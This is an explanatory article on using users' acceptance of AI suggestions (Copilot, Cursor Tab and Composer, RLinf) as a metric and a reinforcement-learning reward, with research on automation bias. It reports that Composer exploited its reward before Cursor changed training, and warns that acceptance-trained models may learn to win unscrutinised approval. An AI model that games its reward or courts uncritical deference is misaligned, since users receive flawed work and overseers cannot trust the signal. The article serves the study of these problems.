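# Training AI models on whether users accept their suggestions

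## How accepting a suggestion becomes a training signal

Many AI products make suggestions that users can accept or decline. A coding assistant proposes the next few lines of a program, an email program proposes a reply or a whole draft, and an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps) proposes a command and waits for permission to run it. The software records what the user does with each suggestion. Companies use these records to judge how well a model performs, to decide which suggestions to show and, in some cases, to train the model.

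A user accepts a suggestion by taking it, for example by pressing Tab, clicking a reply, sending a draft or approving an action. The acceptance rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown. These data are easy to collect because users produce them as they work. But people also accept suggestions out of habit, trust or haste. Acceptance records therefore mix suggestions that users judged to be good with suggestions they accepted without judging, which is called deference.

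### From the screen to the log

Suppose a programmer types the first line of a function that should return the average of a list of numbers, then pauses. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, sends the surrounding code to a language model as a prompt. A moment later, a line that divides the sum of the numbers by their count appears in grey at the cursor. The programmer presses Tab to accept it, and the grey text becomes ordinary code.

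*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes how Copilot recorded responses to its suggestions as of August 2022. It logged one entry when a suggestion appeared and another when the programmer accepted or rejected it. Each entry contained the time since the session began, the action, the prompt and the suggestion. Continuing to type counted as a rejection. Over two weeks, 535 programmers at Microsoft who had agreed to share their data saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted 33,523 of them, about one in five.

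The grey line in the example divides by zero if the list is empty. The log entry looks the same whether the programmer saw this flaw and meant to fix it, knew that the list could never be empty, or did not read the line. Mozannar and colleagues call this missing information the programmer's latent state. To measure how much it matters, they had 21 programmers review 1,096 suggestions and label what they had been doing at each one, using a list of twelve states. A model predicted acceptance correctly 61.9% of the time without the labels and 83.6% of the time with them. Labelling the states afterwards may have inflated the gain, because the programmers could know by then what they had done with each suggestion. Even so, the size of the gain suggests that acceptance depends heavily on the person's situation as well as on the code.

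More recent logs record more detail. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams count suggestions that users explicitly dismissed separately from those they ignored. They also count how many accepted characters are still in place after 30 seconds and after 5 minutes. This is a form of outcome check, which tests an accepted suggestion against something other than the acceptance. It is a weak one, because the division by zero would easily still be there after five minutes. A planted error or a passing test is a stronger check.

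### Three uses of the record

The simplest use of acceptance is as a measure of success. GitHub gives customers a dashboard showing the percentage of code completions their programmers accepted, and tells them in *About Copilot usage metrics* that a high rate "indicates that suggestions are relevant and useful". The Microsoft teams are more cautious about their own experiments. They note that showing more suggestions may increase both acceptances and interruptions, and they judge a new model on a set of measures.

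A company can also use the log to decide which suggestions to show. It trains a second, smaller model to estimate the chance that a user will accept a given suggestion, and the software hides suggestions whose chance falls below a threshold. Mozannar and colleagues worked out where to set that threshold. Suppose a suggestion takes 5 seconds to read, writing the code by hand takes 30 seconds, and tidying up an accepted suggestion takes 10. Showing the suggestion then uses 5 seconds of reading time and saves 20 seconds if the programmer accepts it. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, showing it saves time on average only when 20*p* is more than 5, that is, when *p* is above one in four. (Waiting for the model to respond would raise the threshold a little.) On past logs, their filter could hide 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. *Control Models for In-IDE Code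 Completion* (2026) surveys several filters of this type, including one that removed 34% of suggestions with a false negative rate of 3%.

Filtering can also raise the acceptance rate without changing the model. With a looser setting, Mozannar and colleagues could hide 52.9% of suggestions, 8.7% of which programmers would have accepted. The acceptance rate before filtering was 22.5%. Out of every 100 suggestions, the filter leaves about 47, and about 18 of the original 22.5 acceptances, so the rate rises to roughly 38%. Mozannar and colleagues report 45.6%, using a different formula, and expect that figure to be too high. Programmers might well be happier with fewer interruptions, but the remaining suggestions are no better than before, and programmers lose a few that they wanted. Mozannar and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it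 becomes a target.

The remaining use changes the model itself. A model's weights are the numbers inside it that determine what it produces. In reinforcement learning the model produces outputs, each output earns a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the weights so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. At Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward for code suggestions: 0.75 if the user accepts, −0.25 if the user rejects, and 0 if the model shows nothing. For a suggestion with acceptance chance *p*, the average reward is

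0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is above zero only when *p* is above one in four. The threshold is the same as in the worked example of the filter, but here the model learns for itself when to offer nothing.

This kind of reinforcement learning works best with on-policy data, meaning data from the same version of the model that the company is updating. The calculation that turns rewards into new weights assumes that the current version produced the suggestions. After each update, the old records no longer quite match the current version, so the company has to give users the new version to collect more data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the same practice for Cursor's coding agent.

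Accepted suggestions can also be used as ordinary training examples, which the model learns to imitate. Suggestions that users rejected are left out of the training set. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used individual Copilot subscribers' data for training, including outputs they "accepted or modified", unless they opt out.

A misleading acceptance misinforms a manager when it is counted on a dashboard. When it is used in a filter, it lets through a suggestion that the software should have hidden. When it is used to train the model, it changes what the model suggests to everyone, including people who read every line.

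### What happens when the user does nothing

How much an acceptance means depends on what the log would have recorded if the user had paid no attention. The default response, which is what a user does without effort, differs between interfaces.

When an editor shows suggested code in grey, the suggestion counts as rejected unless the programmer accepts it. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, a programmer can press Tab to accept the suggestion, press Escape to dismiss it, or keep typing. If a programmer keeps typing because they are absorbed in a problem, the log records a rejection regardless of whether the suggestion was good.

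According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, an agent's edits are saved to disk before anyone reviews them, so running the program runs the changed code. The user may then choose Keep or Undo. Staging the changes, the usual step before committing them to a project's history, keeps them automatically. In an older mode that Microsoft will remove in February 2027, a setting keeps them after a delay without any action from the user.

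Prefilled drafts and approval prompts are more like the agent's edits than like grey code, because accepting them is easier than rejecting them. Sending a draft takes one click, while rewriting it may take minutes. An approval prompt requires a keypress, but approving lets the work continue, while refusing stalls the task and leaves the user to decide what to do instead.

The two groups are not perfectly distinct. For a programmer who needs the code written somehow, pressing Tab is less work than typing it. Copilot's newer client can also queue several related edits and show the next one as soon as the programmer accepts the last, which the Microsoft teams call "tab-tab-tab" behaviour. A programmer pressing Tab at that pace may not judge each edit separately. Small changes to the interface can also affect how often users accept or dismiss suggestions. When the same teams stopped ignored suggestions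 from reappearing, dismissals per user fell by 22.4% with the model unchanged.

Automation bias is the well-documented tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount signs that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and also when they held a more favourable view of AI. An interface that makes accepting a suggestion easier than correcting it gives users a reason to leave errors in place, on top of any trust they already have in AI.

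### A careful user and a deferential user

Two hypothetical users each see a mix of good and bad suggestions, where a good suggestion is one that would pass a sound outcome check. Each user's acceptance gap is the rate at which they accept good suggestions minus the rate at which they accept bad ones.

| | Accepts good suggestions | Accepts bad suggestions | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 95% | 20% | 0.75 |
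| Deferential user | 97% | 86% | 0.11 |

The deferential user is an extreme but realistic case. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts in the company's coding agent, and that paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

If 80 of every 100 suggestions are good, the careful user accepts 80 in total and the deferential user about 95, so the deferential user looks more satisfied on a dashboard. But 18% of the suggestions the deferential user accepts are bad, compared with 5% for the careful user. That 18% is only slightly less than the 20% that would result from accepting everything.

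Cursor's simplified reward turns the acceptance gap directly into a training signal. With the careful user, a good suggestion earns 0.70 on average and a bad one −0.05, so the model does better to show nothing than to show a bad suggestion. With the deferential user, a good suggestion earns 0.72 and a bad one 0.61. The difference between good and bad is 0.75 for the careful user and 0.11 for the deferential user. These differences equal the acceptance gaps because acceptance earns exactly one point more than rejection in this reward. Good suggestions still earn more than bad ones with the deferential user, and a very large log might reveal that difference. But more data from this user would not teach the model to hold back bad suggestions, since they earn far more than showing nothing.

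When a careful user's attention lapses, the record of their choices becomes distorted in a direction that depends on the interface's default response. Suppose the careful user reviews only half of the same 100 suggestions, chosen without regard to quality. Of the 50 reviewed, the user accepts 38 good and 2 bad suggestions, and rejects 2 good and 8 bad ones. The other 50, of which 40 are good, are recorded as accepted or rejected according to the default.

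If ignoring a suggestion counts as rejecting it, the log contains 40 acceptances, and 95% of them are good, the same share as with full attention. But 42 of the 60 rejections were good suggestions. Training on this record penalises the model for good work and would tend to make it offer too little. If ignoring a suggestion counts as accepting it, the rejections stay informative, since 8 of the 10 are bad suggestions, but 12 of the 90 acceptances are bad, compared with 4 under full attention. Training on this record rewards the model for mistakes that users never looked at.

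The acceptance gap falls to 0.375 in both cases, so the gap measures how much the record reflects users' judgement, while the default response indicates whether the errors lean towards accepting bad suggestions or rejecting good ones. But a company cannot compute the gap from a log of acceptances alone, because the log doesn't record which suggestions were good.

People who work on or study these systems hold roughly four views of the signal's value. Some think acceptance data is cheap to collect, plentiful and drawn from real work, and that training on it makes better products. Others think acceptance largely records users' deference to the model, so training on it teaches the model to produce suggestions that users will approve without scrutiny. A third, more technical view is that the signal is biased but developers can measure the bias and correct for it. A fourth group worries most about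 self-reinforcement, in which a model's own output returns as approved training data and makes the model more likely to produce similar output again.

The disagreement is about five questions. How often do people accept suggestions that are wrong? What can the pattern of accepting and rejecting show without any check on outcomes? Does higher acceptance go with better results? What do models learn when acceptance is the reward? And what happens when a company repeatedly retrains a model on its users' approval?

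## The case for training on acceptance

Most of the people who favour training on acceptance build the products that record it. They argue that acceptance records show how users react to suggestions in the middle of a task, which published code and paid annotators can't show, though both can teach a model a great deal.

### Real work, at a scale nobody could pay for

Companies often teach a model what people prefer by paying annotators to compare its answers. *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024) explains why Augment Code, which makes a coding assistant, wanted another method. A good completion in a million-line program depends on code elsewhere in it, and an annotator might spend a whole day learning enough of that code to judge one suggestion. The programmer working on the program already knows it. Published code is also mostly finished, while a completion model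 has to handle half-written functions and missing imports. Some chatbots ask users to choose between two answers side by side, but that would break a programmer's concentration.

Augment instead recorded how its own staff and some volunteers edited code, and used the recordings to train a reward model, which estimates how good people would find an output. It then used those estimates as the reward for training its completion model. On the company's internal benchmark, the completion model improved about as much as it would have from doubling its size or fine-tuning on ten times as much data.

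A reward model built from annotators' choices normally needs at least tens of thousands of comparisons, according to Dong. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests code as the user types, handled over 400 million requests a day when Jackson and colleagues described its training. If only one request in a thousand led to a suggestion that a user accepted or rejected, Cursor would collect over 400,000 reactions a day.

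In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues at Tencent (2026) argue that data people are paid to write is expensive to extend and can contain only what those people knew, whereas a programmer who is responsible for the result will keep correcting a bad suggestion until the code works. They therefore trained on the corrected code and ignored whether the programmer had clicked to accept the suggestion. When a programmer's editor requests a completion, the software records the text on either side of the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, it collects whatever is now between those two pieces of text. A second language model trims this to something a person could check in seconds, and a filter removes faulty or unsafe code.

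Tencent's assistant has more than 10,000 daily users inside the company, who each generate about 273 requests a day. The team selected 50,000 examples from these requests. The acceptance rate inside the company rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months of successive versions. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. The internal figures compare different months, so other changes during that time may have contributed. The share of all code written by the assistant grew much less than acceptance did, from 35.2% to 38.3%.

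Developers could train on simulated users instead of real ones, but a simulation is useful only if its assumptions about users are sound. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, trained an autocomplete system with an idealised user who accepted every correct suggestion, ignored every wrong one and never mistyped. The reward counted the typing time saved and subtracted the time spent reading. They found no evidence that the trained system made typing faster than a simple rule that shows a suggestion whenever the language model's confidence passes a fixed threshold. They recommended that further research simulate more realistic behaviour, including typing errors and some randomness. Their result shows that a system may gain little from training on an idealised user, though it does not prove that training on real users would have worked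 better.

### Composer's five-hour loop

Cursor applied this reasoning to its coding agent, Composer, using a method Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026. The product has since been renamed Grok Build (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Cursor does most of Composer's training in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, because a command has the same effect in a copy of a project as in the original. It is much harder to simulate the user, who gives instructions, reads the results and decides what to ask for next. Training on real sessions removes the need to guess how users would behave.

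The method, which Cursor calls real-time RL, repeats five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for them.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these sessions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. A training program calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights in light of those rewards, and applies the changes.
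4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version, and users' responses to it start the next cycle.

One cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. This speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, which the training calculation requires. Write π(*a*) for the probability that the model produces a particular output *a*, and *R*(*a*) for the reward that output earns. The direction in which to move the weights is then

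∇*J* = E[*R*(*a*) ∇ log π(*a*)],

where *J* is the average reward and E is an average over outputs drawn from π itself. In words, the program makes each output more likely in proportion to its reward, and counts each output as often as the current model produces it.

Suppose Composer rewrites several files at once in half of its tasks, users dislike this, and an update cuts the share to one in ten. Half of the sessions in the old log contain the unpopular rewrites. If Cursor calculated the next update from that log, it would train against the rewrites as strongly as before, even though the model had mostly stopped making them. After a few such updates, Composer might stop editing several files at once even when the task required it. The old log would also contain few examples of Composer's new behavior. Jackson and colleagues warn of such over-correction, and add that the reward is noisy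 enough to need large batches even when the data is fresh.

Cursor ran A/B tests, in which some users get a new version while others keep the old one, to find out whether users were better off. The tests involved Composer 1.5, a predecessor of the current Composer 2.5. Edits by the agent that persisted in the user's code rose by 2.28%, user messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error. If the changes are relative and 80 of every 100 edits used to persist, about 82 would persist after the update.

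These gains are modest, though a company that releases several versions a day could accumulate many of them. They also reflect more than initial acceptance, since an edit has to stay in the code to count. But if Cursor's reward uses the same signals, the results mainly confirm that training can improve those signals, which is weaker evidence that users ended up with better code.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that real users are hard to fool. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A model that does this in a simulation gets a higher score and nobody objects, but in real-time RL it affects people who are trying to get something done, and their complaints work like bug reports. Composer did find ways to exploit its reward, and Cursor changed the training after noticing them.

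This protection covers only faults that users notice in time. Composer receives feedback on most edits within an hour of suggesting them, so a security hole discovered a month later would not lower the reward. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer and clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge a complete result instead of a single edit. They are also exploring versions of Composer trained for particular organisations or kinds of work, and real sessions would automatically provide suitable data for these.

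### An open version of the loop

A developer can try the method without Cursor's resources. RLinf, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning, provides a recipe in *Online RL for Code Completion Agent*. The programmer installs a modified version of Continue, an extension that adds AI completions to VS Code. Continue sends the code around the cursor to Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open model, and displays the model's suggestion. It then reports to a training service whether the programmer accepted the suggestion. The service updates the model while it remains in use, making accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely.

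RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the extension records responses to suggestions. Pressing Tab counts as acceptance, and the extension reports a rejection if ten seconds pass without a Tab or the programmer makes some other edit. If a programmer spends twelve seconds checking a long suggestion, the extension reports a rejection before they finish.

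The training algorithm has to work with one suggestion at a time, because that is all a user sees. This rules out GRPO, a popular algorithm that generates several answers to the same prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. The recipe instead uses a version of PPO, which usually relies on a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. RLinf leaves out the critic and uses the user's response directly. This makes the updates noisier, but PPO limits how far any one update can move the model, which keeps the noise from ruining it.

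RLinf tested the method on about 4,000 samples of Python code, keeping 1,000 of them for the final evaluation. The small model's average score rose from 4.532 to 6.897 out of 10, above the 6.545 of a model in the same family with about twenty times as many parameters. But the scores came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, because RLinf did not have enough real users. The experiment shows that the training method works when a consistent judge supplies the reward. Users who press Tab to accept suggestions are less consistent, and the experiment did not test how much that affects the method.

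### When a suggestion saves time

Rewarding acceptance makes sense only if accepted suggestions are worth something to the people who accept them. Mozannar and colleagues measure that worth in time, and the one-in-four threshold in the previous section is a single case of their general rule. Let *V* be the time the programmer needs to read and verify a suggestion, *L* the time spent waiting for it, *W* the time needed to write the code by hand, and *E* the time needed to edit the suggestion after accepting it. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion leads to an average total of

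*L* + *V* + *pE* + (1 − *p*)*W*.

Without the suggestion, the programmer spends *W*. Showing it therefore saves time when *L* + *V* + *pE* + (1 − *p*)*W* is less than *W*. Subtracting *W* from both sides and rearranging gives

*p* > (*V* + *L*) / (*W* − *E*).

Suppose a programmer waits 2 seconds for a suggestion, reads it for 6, and would need 20 seconds to adapt it or 40 to write the code alone. The threshold is the 8 seconds of waiting and reading divided by the 20 seconds saved by adapting the suggestion, or 40%. At a 50% chance of acceptance, the programmer spends 8 seconds waiting and reading, plus an average of 10 editing and 20 writing. The total is 38 seconds, 2 fewer than working alone. At a 30% chance, the total is 42 seconds, so the software should not show the suggestion.

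The threshold can vary widely between suggestions because it depends on all four times. Chitnis and colleagues assumed that a person takes 521 milliseconds to type a character, 40 to read one, and 60 to move their eyes to the suggestion and back. For a six-letter word, reading takes 300 milliseconds, including the eye movement, and typing takes 3,126, so the word is worth showing if its chance of acceptance is above about 10%. A fixed threshold, such as the 25% in Cursor's simplified reward, can only approximate the right threshold for each suggestion.

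The derivation makes three assumptions. The first is that the programmer either accepts or rejects a suggestion without browsing through alternatives. Programmers browsed alternatives for fewer than 1% of suggestions in Mozannar and colleagues' data. The second is that editing an accepted suggestion takes less time than writing the code after a rejection. The third is that a rejected suggestion does not help with the writing that follows, which is doubtful because a programmer may still take an idea from it. If the idea in the example cuts the writing time from 40 seconds to 36, the general form of the rule lowers the threshold from 40% to 25%. Software that relies on the simpler rule would therefore hide some suggestions that are useful to read but not worth accepting.

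When a user accepts suggestions without reading them, verification time is close to zero. If there is also no delay, the rule's threshold is close to zero too, so any suggestion with some chance of acceptance appears worth showing. Time spent fixing a mistake in an unread suggestion should count as editing time, but the programmer may fix it days later, when nobody connects it with the suggestion.

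In practice, the team could not calculate the threshold for each suggestion. Their best model for predicting verification time from the log explained only 13% of the variation, and they expected editing and writing times to be even harder to predict. They could predict only acceptance reasonably well. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, their model assigned the higher chance of acceptance to the accepted one about 78% of the time. They therefore set a cut-off on the predicted chance of acceptance.

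Their system works in two stages. A first model can decide, based on the code and the programmer's recent behaviour, not to request a suggestion. Otherwise, the language model generates one and a second model decides whether to show it. The team tested the system on held-out data from the Copilot logs described earlier. Programmers had rejected 94.7% of the suggestions it would have hidden, compared with about 77.5% of suggestions overall. For every 100 suggestions, the filter would have removed about 24 that programmers rejected and one or two that they accepted. It would also have avoided generating 12.9% of suggestions.

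No programmer worked with the filter during that test. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* describes similar filters that JetBrains, which makes programming tools, has since tried on live users. JetBrains trained them on the same kind of record, counting ignored suggestions as rejections, and added a few fixed rules, such as hiding code that would not compile. In tests with 62 to 151 users in each group, the acceptance rate was 33% higher for Python, 47% higher for Java and 48% higher for Kotlin than among users without the filter. The proportion of code that came from completions fell by 10 to 14% across the three languages, though the falls were not statistically significant. Users seem to have been interrupted less, but they may also have lost some useful help.

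### Acceptance as a measure of success

Companies judged their products by acceptance well before they trained language models on it. In 2016, Google's Inbox email app suggested three short replies to some messages. In *Smart Reply*, Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) called the share of replies that used a suggestion their most important measure. That share was 10% on mobile devices.

The system learned from emails and the replies people had written to them, and it scored possible replies by how likely they were. The three highest-scoring replies were often variations on one answer, such as several ways of saying yes to a meeting. Google therefore added a step that allowed only one reply for each intention and put a refusal in third place if the top candidates included a yes but no refusal. When the team turned this step off, the share of suggestions that users clicked fell by about 7.5%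 in relative terms.

The model scored the three similar replies highest, but users' clicks showed that a more varied set was more useful. This supports the product teams' claim that real behaviour exposes faults that a model's internal measures miss. Google used the clicks to evaluate the design, but trained the language model on replies that people had written.

The main evidence that acceptance reflects something users value comes from Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*. They invited 17,420 people with access to a free preview of GitHub Copilot to take a survey, and matched 2,047 responses to usage records. The survey asked how strongly people agreed with twelve statements, including that they completed tasks faster with Copilot. Each person's productivity score was the average of their answers. They then calculated the correlation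 between this score and various usage measures, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Usage measure | Correlation with reported productivity |
|---|---|
| Accepted, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.24 |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.23 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.17 |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, as a share of accepted suggestions | 0.07 |
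| Unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of accepted suggestions | 0.00 |

The result surprised Ziegler and colleagues, who had reasoned that accepting a suggestion and then deleting it wastes the programmer's time. On average, only 46% of a user's accepted suggestions were unchanged after ten minutes, although 76% were mostly unchanged. In hindsight, the researchers suggest that a rough draft a programmer can rework may help more than a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes.

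The share of shown suggestions that survived for 30 seconds was almost as closely connected with reported productivity as the acceptance rate was, so the table does not show that persistence is worthless. The share of accepted suggestions that survived had little connection with reported productivity, but that measure does not account for how often the user found anything to accept.

Even the best correlation, 0.24, is weak, since it means that acceptance accounts for about 6% of the differences between people's scores. Enthusiasm for Copilot might also lead people both to accept more suggestions and to give more favourable answers. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a faulty Tab key that accepted 80% of suggestions would probably not make a programmer more productive. They recommend acceptance rate for comparing small changes to a model, but advise against using it as the only criterion.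 Their survey measured how productive people felt, which does not always match the results of studies that time people at work.

GitHub has since moved in a similar direction. Its engineers originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised this could favour short, simple suggestions, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. They now also tune it to increase the number of accepted characters that users keep. A newer completion model raised this figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The acceptance rate alone could not have shown whether users were keeping more of Copilot's code or just accepting it in smaller pieces.

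By November 2026, GitHub was using acceptance data at several points in development, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*. One test uses recorded editing sessions in which a user accepted an earlier suggestion, rejected one or saw none. A language model judges what a new version would have suggested at the same moment. GitHub gives versions that do well in this and other tests to randomly chosen users, then compares acceptances, dismissals, retained characters and the proportion of users who accept suggestions on at least two different days. It caps each user's retained characters at 35,000 so that a few very heavy users cannot dominate the average.

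However, the reward that trains this model comes from a language model's grades rather than from acceptance. The language model grades each proposed edit as good or bad, using criteria that include correctness, necessity and fit with the programmer's recent changes. GitHub uses users' reactions mainly to decide which version to release, while Cursor trains its model directly on them.

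## The case that acceptance largely records deference

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long doubted that people's approval of a machine's advice shows that the advice is good. Whether a user accepts a suggestion depends on its quality, but also on the user's workload, habits and opinion of the tool, and on the effort of doing anything else. If these other factors matter more than quality, a company that trains its model on acceptance is teaching it mostly about users' circumstances.

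### Automation bias since the 1990s

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied the problem in the 1990s, when airlines were automating more of the cockpit to reduce human error. They suspected that automation would also create new kinds of error and called the cause automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it.

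In one experiment, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft while watching a map and several gauges. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it overlooked 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

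Students with the aid responded correctly to 94% of the 88 events where it was right and followed 65% of its wrong instructions, which implies an acceptance gap of about 0.29. Some of the correct responses may have come from reading the gauges rather than following the aid. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was actually 94%.

An acceptance log would count the commission errors as successes and leave out the omission errors. If an AI code reviewer finds three bugs and misses a fourth, and the programmer accepts all three fixes without looking further, the log would include three acceptances out of three but not the missed bug.

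In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both kinds of error to attention. People with other work to do look less often for information that might contradict a machine they trust. By then the research had spread from aviation to medicine. For *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate to consult. The experts were more accurate overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice. A time limit did not make this more common, but it did make the experts rely more on the AI, and the resulting errors were larger. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

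The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both kinds of error and notes that the bias varies in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. It also cites a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their text and their own opinions moved towards the views the chatbot suggested. A writer in that position might read a suggestion carefully and sincerely agree with it, partly because of earlier suggestions.

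### A model of effort and default

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, combine the value of a suggestion, the user's effort and the default response in one equation. They assume that a user who gives a suggestion no thought accepts it with some fixed probability. Write *q* for these default probabilities of accepting and rejecting, and *p* for the probabilities after the user has thought about the suggestion. Moving from *q* to *p* takes mental effort, so the user chooses the *p* that maximises

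E[*U*] − (1/κ) *D*(*p* ‖ *q*).

Here *U* is how much the user values the outcome of each response, E is the average over responses drawn from *p*, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. κ (kappa) is the effort the user is willing to make. When κ is small, 1/κ is large, so any move away from the default carries a large penalty.

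The best choice multiplies the default probability of each response by exp(κ*U*), then rescales the results to add up to one. With only two responses, this means that the odds of accepting are the default odds multiplied by exp(κΔ*V*), where Δ*V* is the value gain, or how much better off the user would be with the suggestion than without it. Taking logarithms gives

P(accept) = σ(κΔ*V* + λ),

where λ is the log-odds of the default response, log(*q*(accept)/*q*(reject)), and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

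Suppose a good suggestion has a value gain of 1 and a bad one has a value gain of −1. In one interface, a user who pays no attention accepts 90% of suggestions, so λ is about 2.2. In another, the same user accepts 10%, so λ is about −2.2. The equation gives these acceptance rates:

| Effort (κ) | 90% default: good | 90% default: bad | 10% default: good | 10% default: bad | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
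| 4 | 99.8% | 14.2% | 85.8% | 0.2% | 0.86 |
| 1 | 96.1% | 76.8% | 23.2% | 3.9% | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 90.9% | 89.1% | 10.9% | 9.1% | 0.02 |
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0 |

As effort falls to zero, the user's response comes to depend only on the default. This holds however valuable or harmful the suggestion is, because the equation multiplies value by effort. With a 90% default, a user with a κ of 0.01 would still have an 89% chance of accepting a suggestion ten times as harmful as the bad one in the table.

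The default also determines what a model would learn from an inattentive user. If κ is 0.1, Cursor's simplified reward in the first interface would average 0.66 for good suggestions and 0.64 for bad ones, so the model would learn to show almost anything. In the second interface, the averages would be −0.14 and −0.16, so it would learn to show nothing.

An acceptance rate alone cannot distinguish valuable suggestions from acceptance by default. A user who accepts 90% of suggestions may be paying no attention in an interface that favours acceptance, or may be attentive, have no bias either way, and find most of the suggestions valuable enough to accept.

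Zhu and colleagues themselves set the default towards rejection. They make λ equal to −α*g*(*d*), where *d* is the size of the proposed change, *g* is an increasing function, and α sets the strength of the effect. They reason that bigger changes are harder to evaluate and that people tend to prefer things as they are. If α is 0.5 and *g* squares the size, a user who makes no effort accepts 38% of changes of size 1 and 1% of changes of size 3.

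That choice suits grey code in an editor. For an agent's saved edits, a prefilled draft or an approval prompt, the default favours acceptance, so λ is positive. It may also increase with the size of the change, since a long edit takes more time to read and to redo by hand. Inattentive users would then be most likely to accept large changes. The deference argument is therefore stronger for agents and prefilled drafts than for grey code.

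Zhu and colleagues tested their method mainly to find out which proposals an assistant should make, and they used only simulated users who followed the equation. The tests therefore do not show that real people behave this way. The model also treats κ as a fixed trait of the user, whereas many people would check a command that deletes files more carefully than a renamed variable.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the experiment on 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report* cites, found a similar pattern. Participants looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether a figure attributed to an AI was correct. Half of them had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. In the equation, this extra work would raise λ, making users more likely to accept good and bad suggestions alike. Participants who had to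 enter corrections did let more wrong figures through, and they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work changed how often people accepted suggestions but had little effect on how well they judged them.

Attitudes to AI had a similar effect. Participants who had expressed more scepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught more of the wrong figures and rejected more of the correct ones. They were more accurate overall, but four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, so any tendency to reject figures would have raised their scores. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, though a larger bonus might have led to more effort.

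### Predicting acceptance from the user

Mozannar and colleagues predicted whether programmers would accept suggestions, testing each prediction on a programmer whose data they had left out of training. Knowing what each programmer had been doing raised their accuracy from 61.9% to 83.6%. This information would have added little if acceptance depended mainly on the suggestion, and they concluded that acceptance "may not simply be a property of suggestions and code context".

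The data came from an earlier study by the same team, *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022). The 21 programmers had up to 20 minutes for a coding task with Copilot, then labeled each moment in a recording of their session. They accepted 80% of suggestions shown while they were checking the suggestion, 12% while they were thinking about what to write next, and 7% while they were writing new code. Individual acceptance rates ranged from 14.3% to 60.7%, although some of that spread may reflect the different tasks they were given.

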